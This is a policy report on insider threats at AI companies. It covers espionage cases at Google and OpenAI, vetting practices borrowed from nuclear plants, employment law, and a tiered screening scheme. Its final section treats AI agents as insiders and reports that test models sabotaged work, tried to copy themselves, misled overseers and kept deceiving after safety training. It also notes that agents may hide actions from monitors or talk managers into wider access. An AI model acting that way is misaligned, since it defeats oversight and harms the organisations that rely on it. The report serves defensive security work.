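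In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities. The sanctions law covers significant theft of trade secrets, so the sanctions do not reinstate the espionage finding. The case is good evidence that an engineer can steal AI research, though the evidence that a foreign state directed the theft is weak.

A check before hiring could not have found dealings that Ding began while working at Google. A rule requiring staff to report outside jobs might have helped, but only if he had obeyed it. His uploads offered a better chance of catching him. They averaged about 40 pages a week over the year, a slow theft like Smirnov's. A system that totalled each person's transfers to private accounts over several months could have revealed a pattern that no single upload would show.

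### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted. He has not been convicted, and the account below comes from prosecutors.

OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). People often discussed confidential research and dealings with government in the room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder about two days earlier. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

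Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) gives further allegations from the complaint. On 5 October Alfozan entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. That day he also left a bag in another room, where security staff found it contained a similar recorder and his wallet. Before the first device was installed, he had repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms' capacity and calendars. Each of those questions could be innocent, and a company that raised an alarm over every search for a meeting room would have too many false alarms to handle.

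Prosecutors and Alfozan's lawyers disagree about what his foreign ties mean. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that he allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested and were his to keep. His lawyers say he has lived in the United States for 15 years, is a permanent resident and was about to have his citizenship interview. They also say he booked his family's flights to Saudi Arabia, for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation.

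Prosecutors have not said why Alfozan wanted the recordings. A magistrate judge ordered him held in October but granted $1 million bail on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that prosecutors had opposed his release, arguing that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. The day after the ruling, they asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was due on 3 December.

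Even if all the allegations are true, vetting might not have kept the suspect out. An adjudicator applying Guideline B would have had to weigh his Saudi contacts against his 15 years in America, and could reasonably have approved him. Physical security helped more, because staff found the device within days and investigators identified a suspect from camera footage, which they never managed at Doel-4.

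### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the discovery, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, warning senior leaders and the board that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. These are anonymous recollections, not the findings of an inquiry. Two people also told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach.

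An earlier break-in gives the warnings some support. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business news article about the hiring of insider-threat experts, reports that a hacker entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems that stored and trained the models. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the police, reasoning that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker probably had no link to a foreign government.

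While working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for leaking information, but he considers the dismissal politically motivated.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". They had accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

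The researchers deny leaking anything. Huxiu, citing foreign media, reports that OpenAI's security team opened their personal phones during a leak investigation and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though the messages were gone. In an open letter, the three wrote that the sudden dismissals were destroying the open culture OpenAI had once valued. Huxiu considered the dispute unresolved in late November.

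The missing messages neither prove nor rule out a leak. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information and still be punished more harshly for criticising the company. In the Diaz-Robainas case, the Secretary of Labor could compare the manager's stated reasons with the evidence. The public has no comparable findings about OpenAI's decision.

The dismissals could weaken security even if OpenAI was right, because staff who believe the company punishes critics may be slower to report a suspicious colleague or admit their own mistakes. RAND's second security level includes protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI could reduce the risk by letting an independent reviewer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

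### The hiring of insider-risk investigators

OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting many more people to prevent and investigate such cases. According to Huxiu, Revelio Labs, which analyses employment data, counted 33 openings related to insider threats at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. Huxiu also reports 9 openings at Anthropic in an earlier year, which it gives as 2023 in one place and 2024 in another.

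These figures are for job openings, not the number of investigators either company employs. A former US Secret Service agent told Huxiu's source that both companies were struggling to fill the jobs. Part of the increase may be due to the companies' growth.

OpenAI is advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024 it asked for three years' experience. The investigator would look for threats from staff, outsiders and suppliers, using computer logs, access records and interviews, and would work with the personnel and legal departments.

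Anthropic's insider-risk investigator would respond to technical alerts, look into outsiders who target staff, and hold "sensitive interviews" with employees. The investigator would also use Claude to speed up investigations. Investigators at both companies use three kinds of monitoring software. The first collects security logs from across the company, the second looks for sensitive data leaving it, and the third flags unusual behaviour by a person or device. These tools are similar to the automatic alerts at nuclear plants and have the same main weakness, which is that they cannot detect a conversation in a bar.

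AI companies also hire some senior staff from intelligence and law enforcement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation into these hires. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Former intelligence officers know how foreign spy agencies recruit people, but they may be used to powers over employees that a private company does not have.

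### What the companies disclose

The companies disclose most about how they control physical access. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones. Other Meta employees cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These restrictions follow the nuclear practice of granting access by need rather than seniority.

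Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk. In a filing with the US financial regulator before its stock market listing, it said that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. The filing shows that the company sees a need to verify identities and keep monitoring staff after hiring them, but not how well it does either.

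"Strict personnel vetting" could mean anything from a criminal record check to something like a government clearance. Neither company's statement to the newspaper, nor the job advertisements as Huxiu describes them, reveals:

- whether the company examines applicants' debts, unexplained wealth, health or drug use
- whether it asks about relatives, partners and foreign contacts, or requires staff to report changes
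- which jobs require deeper checks, and how often the company repeats them
- who decides on a doubtful case, and whether the person can appeal
- how many people the company has refused, suspended or wrongly suspected

The companies may do some of this without announcing it. They have reason to keep some details secret, as Britain's nuclear regulator does with its list of minimum clearances. But the American rules for reactor staff show that an employer can publish what it checks and how people can appeal without telling an adversary where its alarms are. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell which of RAND's levels a company meets. Screening, behaviour-monitoring software and restricted buildings suggest that a company is aiming for level 3, but it could still be applying these measures badly.

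Executives may be the least closely watched staff. A recruiter of security staff told Huxiu's source that security teams have no veto over what executives do. A former head of security at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, estimated that 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of someone compromising their leaders. A chief executive who can overrule every check is an insider by the IAEA's definition and has more authority than any engineer.

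AI companies will need to protect any personal information they collect about staff. Cathedral, a security firm in Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, targeted outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer and computer services. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test had reached only a "limited" set of systems and no weights or code. If an AI company also stored employees' bank records or psychological reports with such a supplier, an intruder could reach them in the same way.

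## Applying the nuclear checks to AI research teams

An AI company can copy most of the ways nuclear plants limit access, but fewer of the ways they examine people. It controls its own computers and can decide who uses them, but looking closely into someone's life would require records, legal powers and appeal bodies that usually come from the State.

### How AI research differs from nuclear work

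A stocktake can reveal that uranium is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied model weights, because the originals stay in place. An AI company therefore has to record who reads and moves its files. Police recovered the uranium Smirnov stole, but a company that recovers a stolen file can't be sure it has undone the theft, because it can't know how many copies remain.

Training methods are even harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect that protecting these methods will restrict daily work more than protecting weights does. A researcher who joins a rival takes years of know-how along, and California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

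Research also depends on open discussion and experiment, which makes suspicious behaviour harder to recognise. Reactor operators follow written procedures, so a colleague can recognise a wrong step. When a researcher opens another team's code, a colleague may not be able to tell whether they are stealing it or exploring an idea.

An AI company that required American citizenship, as clearances for nuclear weapons work normally do, could lose a large part of its research staff. Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. The share without citizenship is smaller, because that figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

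AI companies also have no competent authority to help them vet staff. American reactor operators get criminal records through the FBI, and British ones get clearance decisions from ONR. An AI company usually has to rely on a commercial background-check firm, and a person it rejects cannot appeal to a body like Belgium's.

### Which procedures would work

The table lists the nuclear procedures roughly in the order an employee would meet them. The verdicts are judgements, because nobody has published tests of these procedures at AI companies.

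| Nuclear procedure | Verdict for an AI company | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs by what they give access to | Transferable | Account permissions already show much of this |
| Checking identity, employment and education | Transferable | These checks intrude little and can expose false applicants |
| Separating the assessor from the decision-maker | Transferable | It needs only two trained people |
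| Criminal record check | With changes | The law limits which convictions count and when an employer may ask |
| Financial check | With changes | Pay in shares makes sudden wealth common |
| Medical examination, drug and alcohol tests | Unsuitable as routine checks | Impairment rarely causes immediate physical danger |
| Personality test | Unsuitable | It predicts insider acts poorly |
| Polygraph test | Unsuitable | It is inaccurate, and American law bars most private employers from using it |
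| Questions about family and foreign ties | With changes | They should cover contacts and pressure, not birthplace |
| Periodic reassessment | With changes | Jobs and permissions change faster than at a reactor |
| Self-reporting | Transferable | Staff can report outside jobs and suspicious approaches |
| Observation by colleagues | With changes | It must leave out dissent about safety |
| Automatic alerts | Transferable | Most of the work already happens on computers that keep logs |
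| Inquiries and temporary suspension | Transferable | A company can restrict one account without sending anyone home |
| Appeals | With changes | The company has to create an independent panel |
| Two-person rule | With changes | The second person must understand the code, not just watch |
| Least privilege and divided access | With changes | They work better for weights than for ideas |
| Material accounting | With changes | The company must count copies and transfers instead of stock |
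| Removing access at departure | Transferable | It works for accounts, though not for memory |

Financial checks need particular care. At a company that pays partly in shares, a researcher who suddenly buys a house has probably sold some of them. Questions about outside jobs and investments would be more useful, because they address secret dealings like Ding's more directly than a credit report does.

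The nuclear industry's health checks are largely meant to prevent accidents. A researcher with a hangover may write bad code, but a colleague can review it before it runs. If one tired engineer could wreck a large system at night, the company should require a second person to approve the dangerous command rather than breath-test the engineer.

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a forum post from October 2023, gives inconsistent advice on personality tests. Its summary recommends that companies screen applicants for traits such as deceitfulness and coldness, but the post later calls such screening impractical because applicants can hide these traits. The second view is more convincing.

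Controls on data flow are a useful counterpart to material accounting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, would keep model weights on isolated systems whose connections physically limit how much data can leave. Even an insider who defeated the software controls could not copy the weights out quickly. Larger transfers would require encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

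### What employment law allows

Nuclear operators vet people because regulations require it. An AI company that vets staff on its own initiative has less legal protection, because several exceptions in employment law apply only when the government requires a check.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers in the United States from asking applicants or staff to take a lie detector test. A company investigating a specific theft can ask an employee to take one if it reasonably suspects that the employee was involved and meets other strict conditions. The government may test people who work for some defence and intelligence contractors.

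The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers from asking about an applicant's health before offering a job. After the offer, they can require a medical examination if they examine everyone entering the same kind of job. After someone starts work, medical questions must be job-related and necessary for the business. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, the best-known test for reactor staff, counted as a medical examination. Tests for illegal drugs do not count as medical examinations, but since 2024 California has barred most employers from penalising staff over tests that detect only past cannabis use.

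US federal law lets employers use credit reports if the person agrees in writing. Before refusing someone because of a report, the employer must give them a copy. California bars most employers from using credit reports, but makes exceptions for some jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. An AI company could probably use the trade-secret exception for people who handle model weights, but not for most of its sales staff.

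California law also complicates background interviews. Khawam and Schnabel explain that when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a person's character, the employer must disclose this in writing, get the person's written permission and let them request the report. An expert on economic espionage told the US Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate. But a candidate who sees the report can also point out mistakes, such as the investigator confusing them with someone of the same name.

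Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on national origin, race or religion. Immigration law also protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship. Both laws make exceptions for certain government requirements, but a company cannot create such an exception by inventing its own clearance. Asking everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about foreign governments would be much safer than excluding people born in China.

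In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for each use of personal data and limits employers to the data they need. It gives extra protection to data on health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. An employer can use criminal records only where the law authorises it, so a routine check in one country may be illegal in another. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In Germany, monitoring software normally needs the agreement of the works council, which represents staff.

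Britain has kept its own version of the data protection rules. Its Equality Act 2010 bans most health questions before a job offer and treats nationality discrimination as race discrimination.

A company with offices in San Francisco, London and Berlin therefore can't apply identical checks everywhere. But it can set one standard for access and restrict what staff can do alone where the law prevents a deeper check.

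### A company with 2,000 staff

Suppose an AI company employs 2,000 people. Of these, 1,500 have no sensitive access, 400 know its training methods, 80 can access the model weights, and 20 control access and monitoring. The table shows one way to divide the checks among these groups. Like the IAEA's scheme, it adds checks as access increases, but it leaves out medical, drug, psychological and polygraph tests.

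| Group | People | Checks on each person | Checks per person | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive access | 1,500 | Identity, employment, education | 3 | 4,500 |
| Training methods | 400 | The same three, plus criminal record, and outside jobs and investments | 5 | 2,000 |
| Weights | 80 | The same five, plus character references, finances and foreign contacts | 8 | 640 |
| Control of access and monitoring | 20 | The same eight, plus a long interview with an outside assessor | 9 | 180 |

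The company would run 7,320 checks, compared with 18,000 if it ran all nine on everyone. The three basic checks account for 6,000 of the 7,320. Only 100 people would have to discuss their finances and foreign contacts.

If the deeper checks take 20 hours per person, checking those 100 people would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one investigator's working year. Checking all staff would take 40,000 hours and create private files on 1,900 people who cannot access the weights.

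The 20 administrators get the most checks because they could give an accomplice access or delete the evidence of a theft. Vetting alone is not enough, so they also need logs that they cannot alter and a two-person rule for permissions.

The 400 people who know the training methods are the hardest group to protect against. Any of them could explain a valuable method in a few sentences, and adding a credit report to their five checks would not stop a careless remark at a party or a legal move to a rival. The company could instead divide the 400 among eight projects of 50, with each person knowing only one project's methods. Anyone who needs to know several projects' methods should have the same checks as the 80.

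Shrinking the groups is better than checking them more thoroughly. If 40 of the 80 people could do their work through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, they could move to the group with five checks. The company would run 120 fewer checks and halve the number of people who could steal the weights directly.

The company would also have to repeat the checks. If it reassessed the administrators every year, the weights group every two years and the methods group every five, it would reassess 140 people a year. Anyone who moves to a more sensitive group needs the extra checks before getting the new permissions. The company should apply the scheme to people it doesn't employ too, such as a cloud provider's technicians.

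### Vetting foreign researchers

In June 2026 the American government briefly restricted access to two AI models on the basis of nationality alone. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam and Schnabel report that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off access for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the directive might be the start of wider controls.

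Khawam and Schnabel argue for vetting foreign staff according to risk instead of excluding them. Their starting point is an existing US rule that treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They comply with it through technology control plans, which set out who may see what and cover physical security, computer security, screening, training and self-evaluation.

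The proposal has three levels of vetting:

- Most staff need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people.
- Staff who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities need a review of their substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals.
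- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards need a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, with criteria adapted from the American clearance directive.

Khawam and Schnabel also recommend logging what staff ask a model and what it answers. A log of opened files is not enough, because an unreleased model can produce controlled information that no file contains.

This approach is fairer than a ban, and its levels resemble the groups in the example of 2,000 staff. But, as with Guideline B, a review of contacts can still affect immigrants most, such as a researcher who calls her parents in China every week. The reviewer should ask whether anyone has tried to exploit that relationship, and whether she could report such an attempt without losing her job.

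Even after vetting, some jobs will require an export licence for each foreign employee, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The stricter rules for military technology include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to keep such staff out of certain weapons-related tests instead of barring them from models altogether.

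Screening only those whom export rules define as foreign persons would also leave out permanent residents, whom the rules treat much like citizens. Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is a permanent resident according to his lawyers, so such screening would not have covered him. An insider programme should apply the same checks to everyone with the same access, and treat the export rules as a separate legal duty.

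### Proposals for government vetting

A week before the letter to Anthropic, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum does not commit the government to any particular check.

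Several groups had already made similar proposals. IFP (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the government to help advanced AI data centres screen their staff. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), by RAND researchers, compared seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one. It suggested vetting AI staff through a programme like the government's existing screening of transport workers, and proposed security clearances for some employees so that agencies could share intelligence with them.

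Checks like those for US port workers seem more promising for most AI staff than security clearances. A clearance normally requires citizenship, and staff need specially secured rooms to discuss the classified information they learn. The Transportation Security Administration checks port workers against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. It accepts permanent residents and allows people to appeal if they are refused. A similar system for AI could give companies access to the results of government searches without requiring every researcher to be a US citizen.

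Thiergart and colleagues propose a private screening scheme with five levels for staff. Checks range from basic at the lowest level to interviews with the person and their referees at the top two. Only people at the highest level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. Security staff from several AI companies contributed to the draft. It leaves open whether any private scheme could stop a determined foreign state. Details of the levels are in a separate document.

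Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank measures for AI security. Their study, *AI Security Priorities*, recommends adapted vetting, but participants did not rate it among the ten most important measures. Those ten include a national deterrence strategy, better sharing of threat information, and tighter permissions for AI agents.

Government vetting would fill the gap in records, but it could make decisions harder to challenge. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and send companies only a recommendation. A researcher could then lose access because of a mistake that neither the researcher nor the employer can see. The government should therefore fund an independent appeal body whose members can read the secret file, question the agency and order a new decision.

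### Lost recruits

Researchers with several job offers may be unwilling to wait months for a vetting decision or to answer questions about their parents. Khawam and Schnabel warn that treating every foreign national as a risk would drive talent abroad, above all to China, which recruits actively. They do not estimate how many people would leave, so nobody can yet compare this loss with the thefts that vetting might prevent.

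Grading the checks reduces the burden they impose. In the example of 2,000 staff, 95 per cent would never face questions about finances or foreign contacts. A new researcher could start in a less sensitive group while the deeper checks continue. The checks may also become faster. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the American clearance agency uses AI to make very small decisions and then passes the results to a person. This would help most with sorting records, since a referee abroad may still take weeks to reply.

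A company that vets more strictly than its rivals may lose recruits to them. Nevo makes this point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, as part of a wider argument that competition discourages companies from paying for strong security on their own. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise argue that security at leading AI companies should be a national responsibility. A common standard would remove the disadvantage between companies in the same country, but not between those in different countries.

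American policy has also moved towards keeping foreign researchers. In its August 2026 science and technology strategy, the White House promises to attract and retain leading global talent in critical fields (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). The previous year's National Security Strategy had said that global talent undercut American workers.

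### Whistleblowers

Managers can use a vetting programme to punish critics, as the Diaz-Robainas case showed at a nuclear plant. The risk may be greater at an AI company, because disagreement about safety is common and the public often relies on employees to reveal problems. If "dissatisfaction with the employer" counts as a warning sign, suspicion will fall first on the staff most worried about a dangerous model.

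AI research teams can also use the nuclear remedies of leaving safety complaints off the list of warning signs and having someone outside the manager's chain of command approve each inquiry. Staff also need a protected way to report dangers to someone outside the company, such as a regulator. The forum post on insider threats adds that junior employees need to know exactly what their confidentiality agreements allow them to report. Any contract should state plainly that it does not prevent staff from reporting to the authorities.

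Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection in their model of government-enforced standards, but their versions based on federal purchasing and industry certification do not list them among the ways to verify compliance. A voluntary scheme should add them, because staff may be the only people who can tell an auditor that the company ignores its own rules.

Protected reporting will not settle every dispute. Monitoring software may flag both someone who sends a safety test to a regulator and someone who gives training code to a rival, because both have moved confidential files. Investigators can distinguish them by who received the files and whether the person took more than the complaint required. A leak to a journalist is harder to judge, particularly if internal channels have already failed. An independent panel should hear such cases, since the company has an interest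 in calling the person a thief.

### Executives beyond scrutiny

A chief executive could order staff to hand over model weights, dismiss the head of security or approve a friend whose trustworthiness is in doubt. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 security measures from RAND's work on model weights with existing standards and found no explicit standard for vetting investors and others in positions of influence.

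AI companies should assign executives to groups by their power, like everyone else. A chief executive who can overrule the 20 administrators belongs in their group and needs all nine checks. An outside assessor should carry out the checks and report to independent directors, because no employee can safely refuse access to their own boss. The two-person rule should also cover orders, so that releasing weights requires approval from someone the chief executive cannot dismiss alone.

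Independent directors are a weak safeguard if a founder controls enough votes to replace them. In that case, an outside auditor or a government authority should receive the assessment too. Either could still defer too much to the executive, but a refusal would be harder to hide.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can hold the same permissions as staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as a person whose conduct breaks an organisation's trust and could harm it, and suggests that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network make a similar proposal for government systems. Their paper, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), points out that most American insider-risk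 rules refer to people and may therefore not cover AI models.

In tests, researchers have seen AI models sabotage work, try to copy themselves and mislead their overseers. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests do not show models will behave the same way in normal use, but they cite occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is a reasonable description of the possible damage, but the checks for models need to be very different from those for people.

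| Check on a person | Counterpart for an AI agent | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employment history and references | Test results and the developer's published description of the model | The developer may flatter its own product |
| Criminal record | A shared register of models' past misconduct | Someone has to collect the incidents and decide which versions they apply to |
| Nationality | Where the developer built and trained the model | Origin is weak evidence of behaviour |
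| Debts, family and suspicious travel | No direct counterpart; the nearest is the data that shaped the model | Clean data does not guarantee good behaviour |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty and resistance to manipulation | The model may behave differently after the test |
| Periodic reassessment | New tests after every update | Frequent updates leave little time |
| Observation by colleagues | Software that monitors the agent's actions | The agent may conceal what it is doing |
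| Two-person rule | Approval by a person or a different model | Similar models may make the same mistake |
| Suspension | Cancelling the agent's permissions | Other copies may still be running |
| Counselling, fair pay and the right of appeal | No practical counterpart | Managers have to change the system or its instructions instead |

Software's greatest advantage for screening is that it is easier to test than people. A nuclear operator cannot stage thousands of temptations for one employee, but testers can put a model through thousands of scenarios and repeat each one. Martin and Mercer cite research in which models deliberately trained to misbehave covertly still deceived people after safety training. A good test result is therefore a reason to give an agent limited access, but not to stop monitoring it.

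One employee may report another because they differ in character and loyalties, but two copies of the same model share the same flaws, and an instruction that corrupts one could corrupt both. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another. This is better than using copies, but models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses, so a person should approve the most dangerous actions.

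An AI agent can accumulate permissions, as staff do when they change roles. It might also persuade a manager that it needs wider access to finish a task. The company should grant permissions for one task at a time and have them expire when the task ends. Pistillo and colleagues recommend defining in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and formally reviewing a disqualified model before it regains access.

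Deterrence carries over to AI only for the people behind a model. Martin and Mercer propose persuading outsiders that the company would detect any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider. For the agent itself, making the harmful action impossible is a much more dependable safeguard than threatening dismissal.

Thiergart and colleagues also recognise misaligned AI as a distinct insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. Companies can start by adding AI agents to their list of sensitive jobs. In the example of 2,000 staff, an agent that can change permissions would have the same power as the 20 administrators. It should be able to propose changes, but a human administrator should have to approve them.
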